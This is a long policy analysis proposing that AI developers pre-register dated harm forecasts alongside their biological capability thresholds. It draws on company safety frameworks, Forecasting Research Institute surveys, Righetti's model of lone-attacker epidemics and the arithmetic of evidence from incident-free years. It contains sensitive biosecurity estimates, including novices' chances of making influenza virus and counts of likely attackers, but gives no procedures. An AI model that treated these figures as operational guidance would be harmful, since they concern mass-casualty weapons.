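# Pre-registered forecasts of harm attached to AI capability thresholds

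## What does a capability threshold leave unsaid, and what would a harm forecast add?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a government commits to act. The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish such thresholds in their safety policies. Under many of them, if a model can give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, the company must protect the model more heavily before releasing it. The commitment takes effect when there is a trigger, which is an observable finding, such as a test result, that counts as meeting the threshold.

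A developer may respond to a model that has not reached a capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google's testers also use a lower "alert threshold", based on evaluation results and expert assessments, to identify models that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer look and a response plan, even if it turns out to be well below the critical level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), when evaluations indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the advice.

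The agreed response can range from filtering answers to halting training. At its lower level, High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release. At its upper level, Critical, it commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, and makes further commitments for when it can be confident that other developers are keeping to the same standard.

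So a coordinated halt needs either competitors to agree to it or a regulator to impose it. The competitors or the regulator will want some evidence that the threshold is set at the right level before anyone stops work.

### What the biological thresholds claim

The table lists the biological thresholds from the three companies' policies. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 is its threshold for novel ones.

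| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | "Significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks by non-state actors |
| OpenAI, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the work on a biological threat with no human help | Spread of an ability that "could cause millions of deaths" |
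| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back novel weapons | Events comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
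| Google, CBRN tracked level | Give the same actors uplift at a lower level of danger | Material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" |

CB-1 is based on an earlier threshold, CBRN-3, which Anthropic used in 2025. CBRN-3 had the same phrase about people with "basic technical backgrounds" but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. When a model reached it, Anthropic had to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include automatic filters on dangerous questions and answers and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic has dropped most of the numbered levels from its policy but promises to keep these protections or better ones. OpenAI's wording may change soon. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework,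 though Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows OpenAI still applying the April 2025 version in October.

Each row of the table rests on the claim that more people will come to harm once the ability exists and nobody restrains it. OpenAI puts this most plainly, since one can count "likelihood and frequency". It also counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no rate. An attack expected once in fifty years might become one expected once in forty, or once in five, and a reader could fairly call either change a significant increase. A decade without an attack would be unsurprising in the first case and quite surprising in the second. None of the three policies includes a date for its biological thresholds either, or a smaller event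 that should happen first.

Uplift means the increase in what a person can accomplish with an AI system compared with other available tools, and the three companies use different baselines to measure it. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google uses a world without generative AI. Anyone predicting extra attacks would have to pick a baseline first, because help that counts as uplift against the tools of 2021 may be no uplift against last year's models.

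Two of the companies already do part of what a harm forecast would require. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) describes as quantifying risk across its deployed models. The reports must analyse the risk that remains from each type of threat once safeguards are in place, but they need not include a dated probability or a list of expected incidents. When Anthropic looks back at an earlier report, it must discuss changes in its safeguards, decisions to use models internally and goals it missed, but it does not have to say whether the earlier estimate of risk was right.

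Google allows for real-world evidence more directly. When deciding how strong its safeguards must be, it may consider whether past incidents suggest a high or low likelihood of attempted misuse of models at that capability level. This feedback loop is the closest thing to the proposal examined here. But Google does not define "high" or "low" in advance, so the same few incidents could support either stronger or weaker safeguards.

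The lack of a prediction matters most when a company moves a threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic revised CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that the model could replace a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but outsiders have little to check that against. If Anthropic had recorded beforehand how many attacks or near-attacks it expected once a model crossed the old threshold, outsiders could now ask whether it expects the same number for the new one.

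Even the triggers are often unfinished. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 models. An outside firm had asked GPT-6.2 Astra to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work without further guidance. The model had to design the experiment, modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. OpenAI reported that it did not yet have an indicative threshold for "concerning uplift" on this test.

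### Which thresholds count as met

Companies began treating biological thresholds as met in May 2025, but they did not at first claim that any model had crossed one. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections while stating that it had not determined whether the model had passed the CBRN-3 threshold. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although it also lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both were precautionary activations, in which a company adopts the safeguards because the threshold may have been reached.

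Later statements are firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a short online summary of Anthropic's definitions, states that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had likely crossed CB-1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the conclusion of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) that both new models "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. That is below the Critical level, which OpenAI had by then declared only in cybersecurity, beginning with the model Astra in September 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 deserves the Critical label in biology but is not confident. Turner also quotes OpenAI's account of two pandemic experts who tried to get new ideas for biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra and judged it weak at this.

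The amount of harm a company should forecast depends on whether it has found that a model meets a capability threshold or is only taking a precaution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects two extra incidents a year from any model past the threshold and none from a model short of it. If it is sure that its new model is past the threshold, it should expect two. If it activates its safeguards because it sees a 30% chance of this, it should expect 0.6, and a year without incidents would be unremarkable. A forecast that begins when "the threshold was met" therefore has to specify whether that means a finding or a precaution.

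The start date is also less sharp than an announcement suggests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. Ability seems to have accumulated over many releases, and one would expect any harm to build up gradually too, without a jump on the day of a finding.

In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology. Fortune (2025) reported the warning, including the concern that people with no scientific background might be able to make dangerous biological agents. Within weeks, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, so its forecast was correct at least in that precautionary sense. OpenAI did not forecast how many people would then try to make such biological agents, or how many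 would succeed.

### What the proposal would add

The proposal is to write that second forecast down. A harm forecast is a conditional forecast. It gives a dated probability, or an expected number, of specified harmful events, assuming that a threshold has been met. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. Pre-registration means recording the prediction, and how it will be judged, before the outcome can be known. Researchers in medicine and psychology pre-register their hypotheses so that they cannot adjust them to fit the data.

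A complete entry would identify the threshold and its trigger, then list the incidents that should follow if the danger is real, with a number for each. It would also list leading indicators, which are observable events that should come earlier or more often than the main harm, such as failed attempts. It would set dates and state in advance what result would count against the threshold. In another invented case, a company might expect investigators to document, within two years of the trigger, four serious attempts by untrained people to make a biological weapon with a model's help. One attempt or none would suggest that the threshold was too low and that the company was acting well before the danger began. A cluster of such attempts before any model met the threshold would suggest that it was too high.

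The word "calibrated" has two easily confused senses here. Events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of, say, 10% happen about 10% of the time. A miscalibrated threshold is set well below or above the capability at which harm really starts to rise. A well-calibrated forecaster might look at a badly placed threshold and correctly predict that almost no harm will follow when a model crosses it. This is one reason to ask people outside the company for the probabilities, including superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments.

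The companies' claims are also about unmitigated risk, the risk expected if no safeguards are added beyond those already in place. Google explicitly defines its critical levels as those at which models may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". But reaching a threshold triggers added safeguards, so the policy is meant to prevent the situation the threshold describes. A useful entry would need one number for harm with the added safeguards and another for harm without them, and only the first could be compared directly with events.

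A company could record a harm forecast on the same day that a model reaches the threshold, and still add its safeguards then, exactly as before. Waiting for incidents to confirm the threshold would be dangerous, because the confirming incident could be a massacre. OpenAI notes in its framework that some risks are new, and that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never occurred.

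A harder objection to answer is that nobody can credibly estimate the probability of events this rare. The estimate may well be poor. But a company that adds safeguards or stops training because of a "significantly increased" likelihood of harm is already relying on some estimate of that increase, and writing down a wide range would at least show how unsure the company is.

### Where the idea comes from

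No single text seems to make the whole proposal, so it has to be assembled from several strands. The oldest is the if-then commitment. Anthropic describes its original policy of September 2023 as saying that the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain capability levels. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the general form and added that developers should delay their work if the safeguards are not ready in time. Every such commitment also assumes, usually without stating it, that harm follows if the capability arrives and the safeguards do not. A harm forecast is an attempt to state that assumption in numbers.

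In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require AI developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of all the important ways a model could cause harm, that the test tasks represent the real activity fairly, and that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well. They would have regulation require a halt in development if evaluations show unacceptable danger or if the justification is inadequate, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

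The link between a capability and actual harm is an assumption of the same kind, and arguably the one that matters most to somebody deciding whether to stop. It is hard to justify beforehand because most of the evidence does not exist yet. Recording a prediction allows the assumption to be checked later, without the developer having to prove it first.

Sceptics of AI risk have often asked people who worry about it to make falsifiable predictions, so that a year without serious harm can count as evidence. The request is fair, but it applies to the sceptics as well. Someone who thinks a biological threshold is far too cautious should be willing to say how many incidents, and of what kind, would change their mind.

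## What have experts and superforecasters predicted about AI-enabled biological attacks?

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the closest existing thing to a harm forecast for a biological threshold. The researchers asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how much particular advances in large language models (LLMs) would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

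According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short account of the study, the experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of the main workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. FRI invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

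Each participant first gave a probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. FRI then asked for the probability again under each of thirteen scenarios in which testers had found a particular ability in AI in the first quarter of 2026. The experts' median estimate was initially 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% under the scenario in which AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other scenarios led to similar increases.

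FRI describes the superforecasters' answers as similar to the experts'. This somewhat eases the concern that FRI's choice of experts skewed the results. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may have entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious, and generalists with a good record of forecasting geopolitics have less reason to lean that way.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later FRI survey with a very similar question, Parry, Williams and colleagues define "human-caused" to include accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate ones. Under that definition, part of the 0.3% would reflect the risk of accidents rather than terrorism, including accidents in which AI played no role.

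The fivefold rise also can't be attributed to one ability alone. A participant who hears that AI has matched top virologists by early 2026 also learns that AI is advancing quickly, and may expect it to be better by 2028 at everything else an attacker needs. This might explain why different abilities led to similar increases. The forecast is still useful for deciding how to respond to a trigger, because that decision depends on the total danger to expect once the trigger occurs. But a company that removed the virology knowledge from its model could not assume that the risk had returned to 0.3%.

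The 0.3% itself includes some risk from AI, because it is an average over futures in which AI reaches the VCT level in time and futures in which it does not. If p is the probability that AI gets there in time, and r is the risk if it does not, then a consistent forecaster's answers satisfy

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

If p is 5%, r is about 0.24%, and reaching the level multiplies the risk by about six. If p is 20%, r has to be zero. Group medians need not satisfy the equation exactly, but an individual who gave these two answers had to think AI was unlikely to reach the level by early 2026.

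The participants disagreed widely about the steps that lead to an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reproduces some of their other answers, including estimates of the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who would succeed if they tried to make a working influenza virus in a laboratory. The median estimates were 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Individual estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude among both experts and superforecasters, even excluding the most extreme answers. FRI's confidence intervals around its medians for the risk of an epidemic show how precisely the survey estimated those medians, not how much the participants disagreed.

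### The virology test and its early passing

Virologists wrote and reviewed the VCT's questions, which cover practical laboratory work with viruses, including what has gone wrong when an experiment fails. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI model Beam, explains that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures knowledge relevant to risk but does not show whether anyone could carry out an attack. The full set in that report has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, so the test is hard even for specialists.

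FRI's condition was that AI match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher bar than an individual expert's score. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, and most experts expected the study's capabilities in general to arrive between 2030 and 2040. FRI then worked with SecureBio to measure how well virologists do on the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, before the study came out. FRI thinks AI had probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

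Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight biology tests, ten times each. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts.

Since the condition has been met, the median expert's recorded forecast for 2028 is now 1.5%. The mistake about timing makes that figure harder to trust, but it could be too high or too low. It may be too high if participants who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s pictured a system far more capable than o3, perhaps one able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. It may be too low because AI reached the level almost a year before the date in the question, which leaves more time for the ability to improve and spread before 2028. Participants who underestimated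 AI's progress may also have underestimated what would follow.

### What the experts expected from safeguards

FRI also asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and then to suppose that certain protections were in place. In the 50% case, the median forecast was a risk of 1.25% a year without the protections and 0.4% with them. Since the baseline was 0.3%, the experts expected the protections to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. In the 10% case, the median forecast with the protections was also close to the baseline.

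Under these protections, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private so that nobody could download a model and remove its restrictions. They would also guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to check their customers and look for suspicious requests.

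The study has figures for both unmitigated risk and risk with the full package of safeguards. An AI developer cannot put the whole package in place alone, because it controls its own weights and jailbreak defences but not its competitors' releases or the legal requirements for DNA suppliers. Before applying the 0.4% figure to its own model, a company would have to check that the rest of the package existed. If it did not, the company would need another estimate for harm with only its own safeguards in place, presumably between 0.4% and 1.25%.

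The median risk was 1.25% for an AI that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza and 1.5% for one that does well on a written test, though the first ability is surely more alarming. The difference is small and may well be noise in a survey of 46 people. Still, it suggests that the medians are good enough to show a rise of several times over the baseline but too rough to rank the capabilities that cause it. A company could use them to argue that some biological threshold is worth having, but they would not help it much in choosing between two candidate thresholds.

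### What forecasters said after the test had been passed

Some months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a nearly identical question about 2028. The outcome was slightly broader, since an outbreak could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%.

This is surprising because the earlier participants had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the test, yet after AI passed it, a new group gave the old baseline. The two groups differed in make-up, which may explain part of the gap. The test may also have looked less frightening once a familiar chatbot had passed it, and safeguards that companies had since added could have played a part. The study's conditional forecast did not predict how a comparable group would see the risk once the condition was met, which is a reason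 for caution about any forecast of harm that depends on a model reaching a certain score.

Parry and colleagues also report that a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, which is once in 20,000 years, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is once a century. Because the answers vary so widely, the median of 0.3% summarizes them only in the sense that half lie on each side of it.

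The survey accompanied a laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices, and AI helped less than most of the forecasters had expected. Among the 65 people who answered again after hearing the result, the median risk estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked how different results in a repeat of the trial with newer models would affect the risk. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters did not expect such results soon, and their median prediction for the group with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

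A hands-on trial is a better trigger than a written test because it measures something an attacker would have to do. Yet the forecasters thought a fivefold gain in practical success only doubled the risk, while the earlier participants had multiplied it by five for a good score on the VCT. The later figures seem more believable because the forecasters had a real trial result to consider and had seen one another's answers.

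### Righetti's calculation, step by step

A forecaster can answer "1.5%" without showing how a test result translates into deaths. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, tries to show this for one narrow danger he calls lone wolf epidemic terrorism, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus and releases it to start an epidemic. His calculation excludes attacks by states and attacks with anthrax, which need a separate analysis.

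Righetti multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them. O is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside such a laboratory, including obtaining materials and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, which he takes to mean at least a month of effort. E is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

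He estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. In the table, an arrow shows a value that changes when AI reaches his main thresholds.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
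| Would try each year, per million people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Without AI, 20% of the 150,000 biology PhDs could make the virus and 65% of those would overcome the obstacles, which leaves 19,500 people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would produce 0.0059 attacks a year. The same steps give 0.0016 for the STEM graduates and 0.0003 for everyone else, for a total of about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. Multiplying that total by Righetti's 20% estimate for E gives his published baseline of about 0.15% a year.

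With AI, the three groups produce about 0.012, 0.034 and 0.010 attacks a year. The total is 0.056, or one attack every 18 years, and the chance of an epidemic is 1.1%. Righetti's published figure is about 1.0%, which differs slightly because his simulations draw each quantity from a range, while the table has only rounded central values.

If the calculation is right, crossing the threshold also changes who is likely to attack, with most of the danger coming from people who would fail today. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks without AI, but STEM graduates account for about three-fifths with it, because there are so many of them and their chance of success has risen elevenfold.

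#### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-documented input, because the United States publishes data on degrees and household wealth, which Righetti scales up to the world. The evidence on laboratory success is much weaker. He found only one earlier numerical estimate, from a panel of twelve experts who gave novices up to a 5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55% to 75%. The FRI participants' answers imply about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti uses 1% for novices, in line with the FRI survey, and 20% for PhDs, which is between the survey's figure and the panel's.

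These percentages allow for people who give up. Righetti assumes that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out with each doubling of the time required, so of those who put in a month, about 32% continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In the survey answers, about 85% of the STEM graduates' success comes from the few who would persist for at least six months. An AI that only helps patient people finish sooner would therefore add little. To raise the overall rate by much, it would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

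To estimate how often plotters overcome the practical obstacles, Righetti looks at other kinds of plot. In one database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological agents got them. His outer limits are post-war plots to assassinate American presidents, 2 of 32 of which at least injured the target, and elaborate heists, of which only 5 of 23 failed. His figures for this input are inconsistent. The text raises the novices' rate to 50%, but the detailed table gives 26% and the summary table about 33%. The summary table also labels its figure as the share who are caught or stopped, although the detailed table shows that it is a success rate. AI leaves the rate unchanged in the summary table, even though help with planning an attack is half of the scenario, so the entire increase in his printed figures comes from laboratory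 skill and willingness to try.

Willingness to try is the most speculative input. Righetti's review of past cases suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year among STEM graduates. If attempts at epidemic terrorism were as common as attempts on American presidents, the rate would be about ten times higher. He settles on 0.03, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. He gives less weight to the FRI survey here because he found some of its answers unreasonably high. Public records may also be very incomplete. They contain about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

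Righetti's inputs also imply how many people attempt an attack each year, which is easier to check than the frequency of a rare epidemic. Multiplying the number of people by the rate at which they try, without the chances of success, gives between two and three people a year worldwide who spend at least a month trying to turn a virus into a weapon, and about five a year once AI has reached the thresholds. The historical record contains few people who sought biological weapons for mass murder, and they mostly chose agents that do not cause epidemics. So either nearly all such efforts go unnoticed, or Righetti's rates are too high. Police and intelligence services may know which explanation is right.

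#### The thresholds and the results

Righetti defines his thresholds by experimental results. The threshold for laboratory skill would be met if, in a randomised controlled trial, AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who could make an influenza virus from start to finish within three months. The threshold for planning would be met if a panel of judges from the US national security community gave an average score of 7 out of 9 to attack plans that STEM graduates had drawn up with AI in two weeks. Another threshold concerns the discovery of viruses with epidemic potential.

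In one forecast, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if AI reaches the laboratory and planning thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. Expected annual deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000, or to 50,000 if AI also helps to discover viruses. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of annual deaths rises from 2,000 to 8,000.

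Righetti's figure of 2,000 expected deaths is the median of his simulations. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, which is higher than the median when a few very large outcomes pull it up. On his own assumptions, the average would be higher than 2,000, since he puts the toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million, and 0.15% of that is 3,750.

He concludes that the extra deaths, which he values at about $100 billion a year, would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His estimate would also put a number on the "significantly increased likelihood" of attack in OpenAI's High threshold: the yearly chance of a lone wolf epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 1 in 670 to 1 in 100. People could then debate whether that increase justifies a given safeguard.

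GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents its main estimates differently on its web page and in the report itself. On the web page, the author's own estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damage. In the report, 0.1% and 0.6% are the reviewers' medians. The page may reflect a different draft, and the discrepancy is small compared with the width of the ranges, but scoring a forecast later requires one fixed, dated set of figures.

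### Attaching test scores to a calculation like this

Righetti's thresholds depend on a trial with human beginners, but developers usually have test scores long before anyone has run one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect those scores to the risk. The paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk.

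Their method starts much like Righetti's. The analyst picks a scenario and breaks it into quantities to estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Experts first estimate these assuming that attackers don't use AI. The analyst then chooses indicators, such as benchmark scores, and asks the experts how each estimate would change if a model reached a given score. In biology, for example, the analyst could ask what share of STEM graduates could make influenza with help from a model that scored 40% on the VCT, and use the answer as L in Righetti's calculation.

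The experts follow the IDEA protocol. Each makes an estimate alone, discusses the others' estimates, and then revises their own privately, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, and a simulation carries the ranges through to the final result. Murray and colleagues also explore using LLMs as additional estimators, once someone has checked the models' answers against human experts' answers.

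This should yield statements such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Murray and colleagues value such statements partly because events can contradict them. They write that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears in the yearly totals, a review can easily follow. This is very close to the proposal examined here, though they do not say how large a shortfall, over how many years, should lead to a change.

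So far Murray and colleagues have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, where there is more to measure. In biology the connection between score and skill would depend almost entirely on judgement, and the history of the VCT suggests that such judgements may be unreliable. The FRI participants took a high VCT score as a sign of much greater danger, but when a model achieved it, the next group of forecasters saw about as much danger as before. A careful procedure for collecting opinions can reduce some biases, such as deference to the most confident person, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has. The remedy is probably to ask experts to estimate the connection again whenever a new trial gives them evidence to correct their answers, and to keep the old answers on file.

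### How usable these are as harm forecasts

| | FRI study | Righetti's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths from a virus that a lone attacker made |
| Period | 2028 | Any year after AI reaches the thresholds |
| Trigger | AI matches the best of five teams on the VCT | Trial of novices' laboratory skill, plus expert scores for attack plans |
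| Yearly risk before and after | 0.3% and 1.5% | 0.15% and 1.0% |

The two counts of deaths differ less than they appear to, because Righetti's 90% range for an epidemic's toll starts at 100,000, so nearly all of his epidemics would also meet FRI's definition. His lone attackers would then account for half of FRI's baseline risk and two-thirds of its risk with AI. That leaves only 0.15% a year at baseline for laboratory accidents, states and organised groups combined, which seems low. Medians from different groups do not have to add up, but anyone who accepts both sets of figures would need to explain this remainder.

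The two sources are not independent either, because Righetti co-authored the FRI study, he used its survey to estimate several of his inputs, and FRI helped to organise his reviewers. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

The FRI study is useful as a forecast to record beside a threshold mainly because it gives a date. It also has a trigger that testers can check at little cost, and figures for harm with and without safeguards. Its weakness is that it doesn't show how participants got from the test result to their estimates of harm. If 2028 passed without such harm, nobody could tell from the medians whether participants had been wrong about how much AI helps, how many people want to attack, or how easily a released virus spreads. Righetti's calculation would let an investigator find the faulty step and correct it, and some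 of its steps involve events that happen more often than epidemics. But he names no year, and his main estimates assume that nobody adds safeguards.

Neither forecast has full resolution criteria. FRI describes the trigger in one place as matching the best team and in another as outperforming it, and a tie would satisfy only the first description. More seriously, someone would have to decide whether an epidemic was human-caused. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a forecast for 2028 could likewise remain unsettled for years. For Righetti's forecast, investigators would also need to find the attacker. To learn what role AI played, they would need to know whether the attacker had used it and whether it had made a difference.

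Forecasters usually write down their reasons so that others can criticise them, but in biology some of those reasons are kept secret. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, FRI asked for probabilities of catastrophe from pathogens without written reasons, because the reasons might have contained dangerous ideas. Righetti likewise leaves out the details of how an attacker might spread a virus. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean outsiders have to take some of the most important judgements on trust.

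None of the harm forecasts described here has come due yet. FRI's questions concern 2028, so the answers cannot be scored until that year ends. Even the highest median forecast in the study, 1.5%, implies a 98.5% chance that no such epidemic will occur that year.

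## How long must silence last before it counts against a forecast?

Silence is a period in which nobody observes any of the forecast incidents or indicators. How much it counts against a forecast depends on how many incidents we would expect in that period if the forecast were right. Suppose two people disagree about which of the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts of a human-caused epidemic now applies. One thinks the risk is 1.5% a year, and the other thinks it is still 0.3%. How many years without an epidemic would settle the argument?

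The calculations below are illustrations made for this report, not FRI's. They assume that the risk stays the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. They also assume that FRI's figures apply to other years, although FRI asked only about 2028.

### A single rare catastrophe

If the yearly risk is 1.5%, the chance of a quiet year is 98.5%. If the risk is 0.3%, the chance is 99.7%. A quiet year is therefore about 1.012 times as probable under the lower risk as under the higher one (0.997 / 0.985). This number is called the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the quiet year was no evidence either way.

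Someone who gives each rate a 50% chance starts with odds of 1 to 1. Each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 1.012, so after five quiet years they are about 1.06 to 1, which leaves a 48.5% chance that the higher rate is correct. Someone who started out 90% sure of the higher rate would still be 89.4% sure after the same five years.

A likelihood ratio of 10 would be fairly strong evidence, since it raises a 50% belief to 91%. Reaching that ratio would take about 190 years without an epidemic. It takes this long because an epidemic is unlikely in any given year even at the higher rate. If the risk is 1.5% a year, there is a 93% chance that five years will pass without one.

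An epidemic would be far more informative than a quiet year. It is five times as likely in any year at the higher rate, so one qualifying event multiplies the odds for that rate by five. An undecided person's confidence in the higher rate would rise from 50% to 83%, and it would take about 133 quiet years to bring it back to 50%. This doesn't bias the method towards alarm, because small decreases in almost every year offset the rare large increase.

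A few years without a catastrophe cannot by themselves test a forecast of one. Five years without an epidemic are almost no evidence for a sceptic's claim that the threshold was too cautious, or for a company's claim that its safeguards worked.

Assuming a constant rate overstates how much silence counts against a forecast. If AI models keep improving, the risk might start at 0.3% and rise in equal steps to 1.5% in the fifth year. Five quiet years would then leave an undecided person at 49.2%, even closer to where they began than under a constant rate.

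### The rule of three

One can also work out which rates a silence rules out without comparing two hypotheses. If the risk is 1.5% a year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is 0.985ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 200 years. A statistician would then exclude the 1.5% rate "at the 95% level", meaning that if the rate were that high, a silence that long would happen only one time in twenty.

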